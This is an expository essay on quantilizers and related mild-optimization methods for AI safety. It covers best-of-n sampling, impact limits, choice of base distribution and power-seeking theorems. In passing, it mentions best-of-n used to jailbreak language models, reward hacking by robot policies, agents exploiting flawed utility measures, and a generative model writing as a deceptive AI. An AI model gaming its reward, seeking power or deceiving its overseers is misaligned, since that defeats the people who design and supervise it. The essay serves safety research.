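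The guarantee also assumes that hidden costs are never negative, meaning U never leaves out anything good. Carey examines what happens without this assumption. Suppose people choose each of two plans half the time. One has a hidden benefit of 100 and the other has a hidden cost of 100, so on average the hidden effects cancel out and following γ looks harmless. If the second plan has a slightly higher U, a 0.5-quantilizer always chooses it and incurs the hidden cost of 100 without the benefit that used to offset it.

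Carey proves that exact imitation of γ is the only policy with any guarantee when hidden benefits and hidden costs can both be any size. If benefits can be any size but costs have a known maximum, the best guarantee comes from imitating or maximizing, whichever has the higher guaranteed value. Quantilization is the best choice when the hidden effects are mostly harms and γ keeps those harms small. A designer can still get the k/q guarantee when there are hidden benefits, but k must then be the average absolute error in U, so that errors in opposite directions don't cancel.

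### Why not discard the highest-scoring actions as well?

A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring actions, even though these are the ones we should be most suspicious of. The designer could instead throw out the top 1 percent and draw from the next 9 percent.

Removing the top 1 percent of actions gives slightly worse protection against the adversary, who can move the harm to the actions that remain. The quantilizer that draws from the top 10 percent makes any action at most 10 times as likely as it is under γ. The trimmed version spreads the same total probability over only 9 percent of the distribution, which raises that limit to about 11.1. It also has a lower expected U. To bring the limit back to 10, the designer would have to draw from between the top 1 percent and the top 11 percent, which lowers expected U further.

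In the car-painting example, if the designer removes the road closure and draws from the remaining 19 percentage points of the top 20 percent, the expected hidden cost falls from 6.95 to about 2.05. This large improvement happens only because the worst plan in the table is also the highest-scoring one. If the adversary instead puts its budget of 1 on the body shop, the same removal raises the expected loss from 5 to about 5.26.

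Trimming the top therefore makes sense if the designer has reason to think errors are worst there. Suppose U equals an action's true value plus a random error, and the error is occasionally enormous. The highest scores will then come mostly from large errors rather than from high true value. A designer who knew exactly how true values and errors were distributed could work out which score has the highest expected true value. The agent could then take an action with that score instead of drawing one at random.

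However, skipping the top-scoring plans and taking the best one left can be very sensitive to small mistakes about how many plans are overrated. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and U badly overrates the 10 that score highest. An agent that skips the top 1 percent and takes the best plan left always avoids the overrated plans. If U overrates the top 11 instead, the same agent always chooses an overrated plan. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses an overrated plan 10 percent of the time in the first case and 11 percent in the second. An agent that draws at random from the plans between the top 1 percent and the top 10 percent goes from zero to about 1.1 percent. Skipping the top 1 percent helps a lot here, provided that the agent still draws at random.

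Trimming also adds less protection when the dangerous plans are rare under γ, because a quantilizer already chooses them rarely. With q = 0.1, a plan with a base probability of one in a million has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being chosen.

### Best-of-n sampling

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. One obstacle is that an agent can't calculate the expected utility of every possible action. Best-of-n sampling avoids this by drawing n candidates from γ, scoring them and keeping the one with the highest score. Language model developers already use this method. The model generates the candidate answers, and a second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scores them.

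The guarantee has the same form as the quantilizer's. The agent can choose action a only if it draws a at least once in n attempts, which has probability at most n × γ(a). So no action is more than n times as likely as under γ. The expected hidden cost is therefore at most n times the base distribution's, which means best-of-10 has the same bound as a 0.1-quantilizer.

The exact probabilities come from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Let F(a) be the probability that one draw from γ scores no higher than a, and let F⁻(a) be the probability that it scores strictly lower. If no two actions have the same score, best-of-n chooses a with probability

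F(a)ⁿ − F⁻(a)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that no candidate scores above a, and the second is the chance that all of them score below it. For the road closure with n = 5, the difference is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 0.049, almost the same as the 0.2-quantilizer's 0.05. The body shop's probability is about 0.36 instead of 0.45, and the garage brush, which the quantilizer never chooses, has a probability of about 0.18. The expected hidden cost is about 6.9, close to the quantilizer's.

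Best-of-n is less efficient, because sometimes none of the candidates is very good. With n = 10, the chance that all ten fall outside the top tenth is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Beirami and colleagues prove that the selected candidate beats a fresh draw from γ at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is about 91 percent for n = 10. When ties are negligible, a 0.1-quantilizer beats a fresh draw 95 percent of the time with the same worst-case bound, as we would expect from Taylor's theorem.

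An agent can get closer to a true quantilizer by drawing more candidates and choosing at random among the best of them. If it draws 1,000 and picks one of the top 100, no action becomes more than 10 times as likely as under γ, because each draw has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being picked. This requires 100 times as many candidates as best-of-10.

Researchers usually measure how far best-of-n departs from γ with the KL divergence. This is the average, over the actions the agent chooses, of the logarithm of each action's probability under best-of-n divided by its probability under γ. Beirami and colleagues show that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on this divergence, though many papers state that the two are equal. For instance, if a model has only two equally likely answers, the divergence never exceeds log 2, however large n is.

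An average can stay low even when one rare action becomes much more probable, so a safety guarantee needs the largest ratio. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) derives bounds for Rényi divergences, a family of measures that give more weight to the largest ratios as their order α increases. For n = 10, the bound is about 1.40 at α = 1, where the measure is the KL divergence, and 1.66 at α = 2. As α grows, the bound approaches log 10, or about 2.30, which corresponds to a largest ratio of 10.

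The bound loosens quickly as n grows. Beirami and colleagues find very good trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence with n below 1,000, but at n = 1,000 an answer the model gives once in 1,000 attempts can become the most likely result. They also note that other researchers have used best-of-n as an effective way to get around language models' safeguards, or "jailbreak" them. When the score favours harmful answers, drawing more candidates makes it easier to find one.

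## Does a quantilizer stay clear of the limit?

A quantilizer making a single choice usually stays clear of the impact limit if plans near the limit are rare under γ and it can score well without them. If either condition fails, it may often choose a plan near the limit.

The 1/q bound shows why rarity matters. It caps the probability of each plan at γ(a)/q, so it also caps the total probability of any group of plans. Consider the plans whose side effects lie in a band of width w just below the limit, between R − w and R. Adding up their caps gives

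P(quantilizer lands in the band) ≤ P(γ lands in the band)/q.

If 1 in 1,000 of the plans people choose falls in the band, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most 1 percent of the time, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 10 percent. A maximizer can choose one every time, however rare they are. In the car-painting example, where the impact limit is 100, the road closure has an impact of 98 and a base probability of 0.01. The 0.2-quantilizer chooses it 5 percent of the time, the most the bound allows.

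The probability that a quantilizer chooses a plan in the band equals the bound whenever every plan in the band ranks above the quantilizer's cut. This tends to happen when larger side effects bring higher U, which is also why a maximizer pushes side effects up to the limit. The designer should then treat the bound as a prediction of how likely the quantilizer is to choose a plan in the band. If the band's base probability is q or more, the bound is at least 1 and doesn't constrain the quantilizer.

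### A worked example

Suppose, as an invented example, that side effects under γ have an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The chance that a plan's side effects exceed s is then e⁻ˢ, which is about 37 percent for s = 1, 5 percent for s = 3 and 0.7 percent for s = 5. The designer sets the limit at R = 5, removes every plan above it and scales up the probabilities of the rest. U equals s, so plans with more side effects score higher.

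A maximizer chooses s = 5. A q-quantilizer draws from the plans between 5 and a lower cut x, which solves

(e⁻ˣ − e⁻⁵)/(1 − e⁻⁵) = q.

For q = 0.1 the cut is about 2.24, and for q = 0.01 it is about 4.09.

| Agent | Range of side effects | Average | Chance of landing in the last half unit | Chance of exceeding 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows γ | 0 to 5 | 0.97 | 0.44% | 1.2% |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.24 to 5 | 3.06 | 4.4% | 12% |
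| 0.01-quantilizer | 4.09 to 5 | 4.48 | 44% | 100% |
| Maximizer | 5 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

If the designer misjudged the limit and catastrophe really begins at T = 4, the last column gives the chance of a catastrophe. The 0.1-quantilizer is much safer than the maximizer, but about ten times as likely to cause one as following γ. The 0.01-quantilizer is no safer than the maximizer, because its entire range lies above 4. If catastrophe begins at 3, even the 0.1-quantilizer causes one about 43 percent of the time. These figures are for a single choice, and the overall chance of a catastrophe grows as the agent makes more choices.

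The designer can also start from an acceptable risk and solve for q. With T = 4, keeping the chance of catastrophe to 5 percent requires q to be at least 0.23. No quantilizer can keep it to 1 percent, since even following γ carries a risk of 1.2 percent.

If the limit is in the right place, the maximizer is safe too, and it gets a U of 5, while the 0.1-quantilizer averages 3.06. Quantilizing lowers average U in every case and helps only when the limit or the impact measure is wrong.

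Diminishing returns don't make a quantilizer stop sooner. Changing U from s to √s doesn't change any of the side-effect figures in the table, because a quantilizer uses only how U ranks the plans. Under the scaled penalty described earlier, the agent did stop at a moderate level, because each further unit was worth less to it.

### When plans near the limit are common

The exponential distribution is favourable to the quantilizer because large side effects are much rarer than small ones. Suppose instead that side effects under γ are uniform between 0 and 1, and the limit is 1. If U rises with side effects, a 0.1-quantilizer always produces side effects between 0.9 and 1. If catastrophe begins at 0.95, the quantilizer causes a catastrophe 50 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for following γ.

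*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses, among other decision rules, a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every option the same probability. Whether such an agent stays away from an impact limit depends on how many of the options have large side effects. If most of them do, an option drawn from the base distribution will usually have large side effects.

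A base distribution copied from people can have the same fault if those people work under a limit. Many drivers on an empty road travel close to the speed limit, so an agent that quantilizes over their behaviour and gains from going faster will drive at the limit too.

Setting the limit very low can also make plans near it common. In the exponential example, a limit of 0.1 removes about 90 percent of the plans, and the side effects of the rest are almost uniform between 0 and 0.1. A 0.1-quantilizer then always picks a plan with side effects between about 0.0895 and 0.1. The low limit still reduces side effects, but the quantilizer stays only just below it. If even this limit is slightly too high, the quantilizer is likely to exceed the catastrophe threshold, just as a maximizer would. For quantilizing to add much protection, the limit has to be far out in the tail of γ, at a level that people's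 plans seldom reach.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the shape of that tail. Suppose side effects follow the upper half of a bell curve, again with a mean of 1 and a limit of 5. Only about 0.13 percent of the allowed plans exceed 4, compared with 1.2 percent in the exponential case. If catastrophe begins at 4, the 0.1-quantilizer causes one about 1.3 percent of the time, and the 0.01-quantilizer about 13 percent. In either case, a few hundred examples of human behaviour would include at most a handful of plans above 4, which would give a designer little direct evidence about this part of the tail.

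The size of the harm matters as well as its frequency. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that whether a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. When very large discrepancies are common enough, optimizing the measure can be counterproductive. A quantilizer whose plans rarely go near the limit may therefore still be a bad choice if the few that do are extremely harmful.

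### When a high score requires large side effects

MIRI's summary of Taylor's work mentions an AI that tries to make money on the stock market even if that causes a crash. Few human trades are large enough to disturb a market, so a limit on disturbance would lie far out in the tail of γ. But a good trade earns more when it is larger. If the top 1 percent of trades by expected profit are also the largest 1 percent, a 0.01-quantilizer makes only very large trades.

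If U is unrelated to side effects, selecting plans with high U doesn't change the distribution of side effects. In the exponential example, the chance of exceeding 4 stays at about 1.2 percent, the same as under γ, whether q is 0.1 or 0.01. If tidy plans tend to score higher, perhaps because skilled painters spill less, the quantilizer tends to choose plans further below the limit than γ does. If plans with smaller side effects always score higher, the 0.1-quantilizer draws only from plans with side effects below about 0.1.

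Many tasks fall between these cases. Suppose larger side effects raise U until s = 2, when the task is complete, and add nothing after that. About 13 percent of the allowed plans complete the task, and they all have the same U. A 0.1-quantilizer that draws from them in proportion to γ picks a plan with s above 4 about 9 percent of the time. So does a 0.01-quantilizer, because lowering q doesn't change how it chooses among plans with equal U. In the case where U kept rising with s, the 0.01-quantilizer exceeded 4 every time.

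Whether a quantilizer stays clear of the limit depends on how it breaks ties. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a quantilizer divides its probability among plans tied at the cut in proportion to the base distribution. Carey's definition lets the designer order tied plans in any way. If the tied plans with the largest side effects come first, the 0.01-quantilizer again draws only from plans with side effects above 4.09. If those with the smallest side effects come first, the 0.1-quantilizer stays between 2 and about 3.3. The 1/q bound holds for all three rules, so a designer might as well break ties in favour of low impact.

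Exact ties are unusual when success is uncertain. In the car-painting example, the road closure has an expected U of 0.9999 and the body shop 0.998, so a 0.01-quantilizer always chooses the road closure. The designer could treat all plans within 0.005 of the best as tied. Four plans qualify, with a total base probability of 0.26, so an agent that draws among them in proportion to γ closes the road about 3.8 percent of the time.

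This alternative rule replaces the fraction q with a margin below the best score. It is less likely than a quantilizer to allow mediocre plans, but more likely to leave only plans with large side effects. In the exponential example with U = s, every plan within 10 percent of the best score has side effects between 4.5 and 5, so the agent would always choose a plan in that range. The 0.1-quantilizer does so 4.4 percent of the time.

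Designers can try to make sure that an ordinary plan scores well. If the task is to make one paperclip, they can cap U at one paperclip and give the agent simple machinery for melting and stretching steel. If it is to paint a car, they can leave good paint and a sprayer in the garage. People can be fairly confident that a safe plan exists because they could carry it out themselves, and many similar plans probably exist too. A quantilizer, or an agent that draws from plans close to the best score, would then have plenty of safe plans to choose from. This is harder to arrange for a task that nobody knows how to do.

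Some tasks may have no safe plan that scores well. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers an agent that copies what a good person would do. This agent is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry problems, because both are improbable under the base distribution. Lowering q makes both more likely. If every way to solve a problem had large side effects, any agent that solved it would cause them, however mildly it optimized.

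The problem then lies in U or in the task itself. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flawed rewards, makes a similar point about training. It argues that reducing optimization pressure can't fix an unreliable reward signal, and that reshaping the reward can't withstand optimization that is too aggressive. It therefore recommends using both protections together.

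### How small should q be?

A quantilizer can miss good, safe plans if q is so large that it lets in too many mediocre ones, or so small that only the harmful plans at the very top of the ranking remain.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of a misleading score. A system can produce three outputs:

| Output | Base probability | Proxy score | True acceptability |
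|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.4 |

The proxy is useful for comparing the two common outputs, but it gives the highest score to the third, which is rare and the least acceptable. A maximizer therefore always produces that output.

The paper doesn't apply a quantilizer to this example, but the results are easy to calculate. Following the base distribution gives an average acceptability of about 0.74. A 0.51-quantilizer drops the second output and raises the average to 0.88. With q = 0.1, the third output appears 20 percent of the time and the average falls to 0.80. With q = 0.02, the quantilizer always produces the third output and the average falls to 0.4. The average proxy score rises at every step, as U did in the car-painting example.

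Experiments with robots show a similar pattern. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The model generates 75 candidate actions, and a separate verifier scores them. A softened rule draws one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Like a quantilizer, this rule limits how much the agent relies on the score, though it isn't exactly a quantilizer.

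Without any selection, the robot safely completed 43.8 percent of tasks. Softened selection raised this by about 8 to 9 percentage points at its better settings, but a very soft setting lost most of the gain. Selecting too sharply favored options with overestimated scores, while selecting too softly left useful information unused. No single setting was best for both task completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error. The paper calls softening the selection a modest remedy.

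*"How conservative" should the partial maximisers be?* argues that there is no principled way to set q. In one world, true performance may collapse as soon as q drops below some value, while in another, q may have to be below that value to be of much use. No single q is good in both worlds, so a designer who can't tell which one the agent is in can't tell which q to choose. The designer also can't measure the collapse directly, because that would require the true utility function that U was meant to replace.

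The exponential example has the same difficulty. A q of 0.01 makes catastrophe certain when T = 4 if U rises with side effects, but if U is unrelated to them, the same q adds no danger and gives a better result than q = 0.1. A designer could check which case is closer to the truth by sampling plans from γ and comparing their U with their measured impact. This doesn't require knowing the true utility function, but it does require enough samples from the top of the ranking, where plans are rare. It also can't reveal side effects that the impact measure misses.

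### When the impact measure is wrong

A maximizer with many plans to choose from finds the one whose side effects the impact measure underestimates most. A quantilizer is less likely to do this. To see how much less likely, suppose that U equals the true side effects in the exponential example, and that the measure underestimates half of the plans by 20 percent and overestimates the other half by 20 percent, regardless of their side effects. The limit on measured impact is still 5, so an underestimated plan can have true side effects of up to 6.25.

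The maximizer chooses a plan whose side effects the measure underrates, and its true side effects are 6.25. The designer removes the plans whose measured impact is above 5, and the 0.1-quantilizer draws from the best tenth of the rest. Its true side effects exceed 5 about 2.4 percent of the time, compared with about 24 percent for the 0.01-quantilizer. Neither the agents nor the designer needs to know which plans the measure underrates.

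Quantilizing offers more protection against large errors that are rare under γ, such as the earlier plan with a measured impact of 3 and true side effects of 1,000. If one plan in a million has such an error, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses one at most about once in 100,000 choices, even if those plans have the highest U. But if one plan in 20 has such an error, the 0.1-quantilizer may choose such a plan half the time.

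A quantilizer therefore complements a safety margin by protecting against rare errors of any size, as long as the expected harm under γ is small. The margin covers common errors of a known, moderate size.

### Combining a limit with a quantilizer

In the worked example, the designer removed plans over the limit before the agent ranked any. The designer could also rank these plans last, or let the agent draw from the full distribution and reject the drawn plan if it is over the limit. Let β be the probability under γ that a plan exceeds the limit, about 0.0067 in the exponential example.

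Removing the plans that exceed the limit before quantilizing multiplies the base probability of every remaining plan by 1/(1 − β), where β is the share of γ removed. A q-quantilizer can then make a plan at most 1/(q(1 − β)) times as likely as it was under the original γ. When β is small, this bound is close to the usual 1/q. When the limit excludes half of γ, the bound for a 0.1-quantilizer doubles from 10 to 20.

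Ranking over-limit plans last keeps the original 1/q bound. As long as the allowed plans have a total base probability of at least q, the quantilizer never picks one over the limit. But if 95 percent of plans by base probability exceed the limit, the allowed plans fill only half of the 0.1-quantilizer's top tenth, so it breaks the limit half of the time. Removing the over-limit plans before quantilizing would keep it within the limit, but could make some plans 200 times as likely as under γ. To avoid both results, a designer could tell the agent to do nothing whenever too few plans are allowed.

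If the agent rejects a plan after drawing it and then does nothing, every allowed plan stays within the 1/q bound. If it draws again, the rejected plans' probability moves to the allowed plans that the quantilizer might choose. These may become up to 1/(q − β) times as likely as under γ, provided that β is smaller than q.

The table compares the four methods for U = s, with the limit at 5. The factor is the largest ratio of an allowed plan's probability to its original probability under γ.

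| Method | Factor, q = 0.1 | Last half unit, q = 0.1 | Factor, q = 0.01 | Last half unit, q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove before ranking | 10.1 | 4.4% | 101 | 44% |
| Rank last | 10 | 4.4% | 100 | 44% |
| Reject and do nothing | 10 | 4.4% | 100 | 33% |
| Reject and draw again | 10.7 | 4.7% | 307 | 100% |

With q = 0.1, the choice of method makes little difference. With q = 0.01, about two-thirds of the first draws are over the limit, because the quantilizer draws from the top 1 percent of a distribution that still includes plans over the limit. The allowed plans in that top 1 percent all have side effects between about 4.6 and 5, so an agent that redraws until it gets an allowed plan always ends up within half a unit of the limit. With q = 0.005, every draw is over the limit, so the agent either never acts or keeps drawing forever.

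Doing nothing after a rejection is the most cautious choice if inaction is safe, but it may be the most dangerous choice for an agent already driving on a highway. Ranking over-limit plans last is the better default when enough plans are allowed, because it keeps the 1/q bound and always produces an allowed plan.

The same choice arises with best-of-n sampling. If the agent discards candidates over the limit and keeps drawing until it has n allowed ones, it removes plans before ranking. If it gives those candidates the lowest possible score, it ranks them last and breaks the limit only when all n exceed it. If it checks only the winner and draws n new candidates when the winner is over the limit, it rejects after the draw. When U rises with side effects, rejecting after the draw gives the same result as removing plans first, because the winner is within the limit only if all n candidates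 are. But it may take many more draws when n is large.

A designer can also subtract an impact penalty from U before the ranking. This changes which plans are in the top fraction but not the 1/q bound. Suppose U = √s, the limit is 5, and the designer first removes plans over the limit. A penalty of 0.25 per unit of s makes s = 4 the best level, but the 0.1-quantilizer still draws from 2.24 to 5, as it did without the penalty. A penalty of 0.5 makes s = 1 the best level, and the quantilizer draws only from about 0.87 to 1.14, far below the limit.

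## Where could a safe base distribution come from?

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost can be up to 1/q times that of its base distribution, γ, and its chance of choosing a plan just below the impact limit can increase by up to the same factor. A good γ therefore has to make both disasters and near-limit plans rare. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a trusted distribution would come from.

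Checking that a distribution is good enough is also hard. Suppose the designer uses q = 0.1 and wants at most a 1 in a million chance of disaster per choice. The base probability of disaster must then be at most 1 in 10 million. If n human demonstrations include no disaster, the true rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, by a standard rule of thumb, so the designer would need about 30 million disaster-free demonstrations. Near-limit plans are easier to check because the designer can tolerate them more often. Keeping them to 1 percent of the quantilizer's choices requires a base probability of at most 1 in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 demonstrations with no such plan to confirm.

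### Human demonstrations

Human behavior is the obvious source of a safe base distribution. Many people have painted cars, and hardly any of them closed a road to do it. A designer can record what people do or train a model to predict it.

Carey treats the designer as a teacher who supplies a proxy utility, U, and a set of demonstrations. The teacher may forget to include some kinds of failure in U, but shouldn't often commit them while demonstrating. Under this assumption, γ's average hidden cost is at most some small number k.

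Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the hidden effects are all harms, but the best q may still be 1, which is plain imitation. The guaranteed value is expected U minus k/q, so quantilizing beats imitation only if

gain in expected U > k(1/q − 1).

In the car-painting example, the 0.2-quantilizer gains 0.1 in expected U over the people it copies, and 1/q − 1 is 4, so its guarantee is better than imitation's only if the average hidden cost of human plans, k, is below 0.025 on the same scale as U. If U is nearly the same for every plan, imitation has the better guarantee unless k is tiny. If k is zero, the agent can safely maximize over everything people do, since none of it has a hidden cost. If k is above zero, maximizing would make sense only if expected U grew faster than 1/q as q shrank, which Carey regards as pathological.

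For a real task, he names four conditions under which quantilizing should do better than imitating:

- The task needs only a modest improvement on what people already do.
- People have put everything important into either U or the demonstrations.
- The agent doesn't reduce the frequency of very large benefits that nobody has noticed.
- U rises enough among the better plans to make it worth departing from imitation.

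Painting a car could plausibly meet all four conditions. Carey thinks a fully general, autonomous task would not, because its distant consequences could be extremely good or extremely bad. For such a task, imitation is the only policy with a guarantee. That favours projects that copy human reasoning, such as brain emulation, but these could produce a mind that thinks faster than people but no better. In 2019 he considered it an open question whether any realistic and important task was suitable for quantilizing.

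A very accurate model of people creates another difficulty, because it might predict with near certainty that a particular person will brush the car in the garage, which leaves the quantilizer with only one plan. The designer could restore some variety by asking what the person would do in slightly different circumstances, for example if the options came in another order, the room were a little colder or a random word had just crossed the person's mind. This seems harmless for most decisions, but varying the temperature would be a poor way to decide whether to wear a jacket, because it changes the right answer.

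### Butterfly effects

In 2015, Jessica Taylor worried that most ordinary human actions might turn out either very good or very bad, because small actions can have large effects through long chains of events. People can't tell which actions will turn out well, but a superintelligent agent perhaps could.

For people who follow γ, these harms and benefits may roughly cancel. But if the harmful actions have a slightly higher U, a quantilizer may keep the harms and lose the benefits, as in the earlier case of two plans with opposite hidden effects.

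If U is unrelated to these distant effects, the top of the ranking contains the same mix of them as the rest of γ, so the harms and benefits still cancel. But an agent that predicts consequences well may find that some harmful actions score higher. For example, leaving for the paint shop at a particular minute might lead to an accident across town that empties the queue at the body shop.

Better prediction can therefore make a quantilizer more dangerous even though γ hasn't changed. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when the ordinary actions in γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Taylor asked whether designers could shield the agent's choices from butterfly effects, but left the question open. The worry seems smaller for short tasks with a narrow U, where distant consequences are less likely to affect the ranking.

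### People who already work under limits

People subject to a limit often settle just below it, which economists call bunching. For example, many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms between 1995 and 2007 and found that far more stop at 49 employees than a smooth distribution of sizes would predict. The paper estimates that the laws cost firms the same amount as a 2.3 percent tax on labour, so even a fairly modest cost can produce visible bunching.

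An agent that quantilizes over these managers' decisions would inherit their boundary-seeking, because it is part of the base distribution γ and sampling from γ can't remove it. Suppose 8 percent of the plans that people choose under a limit fall in a narrow band just below it, and U rises with side effects. A 0.1-quantilizer would then choose a plan in that band 80 percent of the time.

If thousands of people have worked just below a limit without a disaster, that region is probably safe for actions like theirs, and the 1/q bound on disasters still applies. This evidence is weaker if the agent works on a much larger scale, or if the harm appears only when many people approach the limit at once. To avoid bunching, a designer could collect demonstrations from before the limit existed, or from people who don't know about it. Some of their plans will exceed the limit, but the designer can remove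 those, and the rest should not cluster just below it.

### Giving every option the same probability

A designer who has no demonstrations might give every option equal probability. The resulting distribution depends on how the designer describes the options. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* points out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination. Random movements mostly achieve nothing, while bringing about a randomly chosen outcome can take a lot of competence and control.

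The paper proves its result for quantilizers that choose among outcomes. In its simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can either die to a ghost immediately or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. Survival counts as power because it keeps more outcomes within reach. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. With a uniform base distribution and q = 1/3, the quantilizer takes the best outcome, so it survives under four of the six assignments and dies under two. With q = 2/3, it draws from the best two outcomes, so death is never more likely than survival: the quantilizer has an even chance of dying under four assignments and always survives under the other two.

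The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger one that contains n copies of it, meaning that swapping outcomes can turn the small set into n different parts of the larger one. Among all the ways to rearrange any utility function's values over the outcomes, at least n times as many make the quantilizer favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. If the larger set contains the outcomes that require power, the quantilizer tends to seek power under most arrangements.

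Changing q doesn't help on average. Over the six Pac-Man assignments, the chance of death averages one third for both quantilizers, a maximizer and an agent that picks an outcome at random. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes that require power, because a uniform γ gives every outcome the same probability. MIRI had hoped that a quantilizer would avoid seizing resources because such plans would be unlikely under γ, but a uniform γ doesn't make them so.

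The theorem counts every arrangement of a utility function equally, whereas designers choose goals for a reason. The paper includes the caveat that it doesn't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power against human interests. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad examines how far such theorems bear on how likely AI is to pose a threat. But a designer choosing γ needs only the weaker conclusion that ignorance about which plans are normal is not a safe default.

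Any γ has to be safe among the plans that accomplish something, as well as overall. Suppose 90 percent of the plans in γ achieve nothing, 5 percent are useful and safe, and 5 percent are useful and dangerous. One random draw is dangerous only 5 percent of the time. But people who want a useful machine will probably rerun it until it does something, and half of the plans that do something are dangerous.

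### Weighting plans by impact

Another proposal uses the impact measure to build γ. Each plan gets a weight that falls as its impact score rises, for example

γ(a) ∝ e^(−λ × impact(a)),

where a larger λ favours gentle plans more strongly. The designer doesn't need a model of human behaviour, and the agent is both mild and explicitly biased towards low impact.

One weakness is that there may be many more ways to have a large impact than a small one. If the number of plans with impact s grows like e^(μs), their total weight scales like e^((μ − λ)s). When μ is greater than λ, most of the probability lies on the plans with the most impact, even though each has a tiny weight. The designer would need at least a rough count of the plans to choose λ.

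The other, more serious weakness is that this γ contains the same errors in the impact measure that the designer wanted quantilizing to protect against. With λ = 1, the plan with a measured impact of 3 and true side effects of 1,000 gets e⁻³, or 5 percent, of the weight of a plan with no measured impact, because its probability comes from the mistaken score. Under a γ taken from people, the plan would be rare if people rarely chose it, whatever its score.

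A designer could combine the two sources by taking γ from people and then multiplying each plan's probability by e^(−λ × impact). In the previous section's exponential example, U rose with side effects, and the designer had already removed every plan above the limit of 5. Setting λ = 1 there at most doubles any remaining plan's probability before quantilizing, so the 0.1-quantilizer can make a plan at most about 20 times as likely as people do, instead of 10 times. But the chance that the chosen plan's side effects land between 4 and 5 falls from 12 percent to about 0.3 percent. A plan that people choose once in a million times still has at most about a 20 in a million chance, even if the measure badly underestimates its impact. This seems better than using either source alone, although it needs both a model of people and an impact measure that is right most of the time.

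### Targeted impact

Taylor also proposed "targeted-impact quantilization", which keeps γ unchanged but narrows what the guarantee has to cover. The designer specifies a restricted domain in which the agent must have low impact, without requiring low impact overall. According to MIRI, the hope is to gain more of the benefits of maximizing without a proportional rise in harm.

For the car painter, the restricted domain could be everything outside the garage. We could group together all the plans with the same effects outside. The agent quantilizes over the groups, then takes the plan with the highest U in the group it draws. This puts no limit on optimization inside the garage. No group becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under γ, so the bound still holds for any harm that depends only on what happens outside.

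The people and property inside the garage lose their protection. If U measures only the paint, the agent may ruin the car's windows to get a slightly better coat. The designer also has to draw the boundary correctly, because a plan that looks the same from outside at first may release fumes later. And if nearly every plan has distinct effects outside, each group contains one plan and the agent gains nothing.

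*Quantilizers and Generative Models* questions whether Taylor's variant improves on ordinary quantilization. The post finds that her condition for targeted impact leads to the same algorithm, and its author can't identify where the extra benefit comes from. The author says this may be a misunderstanding and asks for a clearer account.

### Could a pretrained language model serve as γ?

A language model pretrained on a large body of human writing is the closest thing designers have to a general model of human behaviour. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting one with the statement that a good person wants to accomplish a given task, then having it generate that person's description of how to do it. Each sample is a plan, and the agent can rank these plans by U.

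This γ reflects what people write, which differs from what they do. For example, roads close for trivial reasons more often in fiction than in life. *Pretraining language models with human preferences* (2023) notes that internet text also contains falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code, which models learn to imitate. It tested five other training objectives and got the best results from conditional training, in which the model learns how text varies with a score for human preference. Asking such a model for high-scoring text should make γ safer where the score is accurate, but the score is another proxy for what people prefer.

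The prompt also moves γ away from ordinary text. If a fraction p of the training text fits the prompt, conditioning on it can make a passage up to 1/p times as likely, the same factor as for a quantilizer with q = p. A prompt that fits one passage in 1,000, followed by a 0.1-quantilizer, can therefore make a plan up to 10,000 times as likely as it was in the original model, but the designer's guarantee covers only the factor of 10 from the quantilizer.

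*Quantilizers and Generative Models* warns that the model may, for example, continue the text as someone who mistakenly believes they are good. If the prompt asks for an unusually capable person, the model may write as a brilliant biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. With enough sampling, it may write as a deceptive AI posing as that biologist. One reply to the post argues that the trade-off between filtering and safety matters less than whether the training distribution was safe in the first place.

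Another reply suggests asking only for fairly good work and feeding the results back into training, so that the model's fairly good work gradually improves. This avoids suddenly asking for superhuman ability. But after several rounds, γ consists largely of the model's own output and is less closely tied to human behaviour. The post's author thinks a continuous path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous model.

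Even perfectly chosen training data wouldn't guarantee a safe base distribution, because a model only approximates the people who produced the data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that earn reward while staying close, as measured by KL divergence, to a predictive model of a trusted person. It describes quantilization as a closely related approach.

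Suppose the trusted person never closes the road, but the model gives closing it a 0.1 percent chance. An agent that matches the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the person. Training pushes a model to give reasonable probability to what people do, but it pushes much less toward ruling out every action that people never take.

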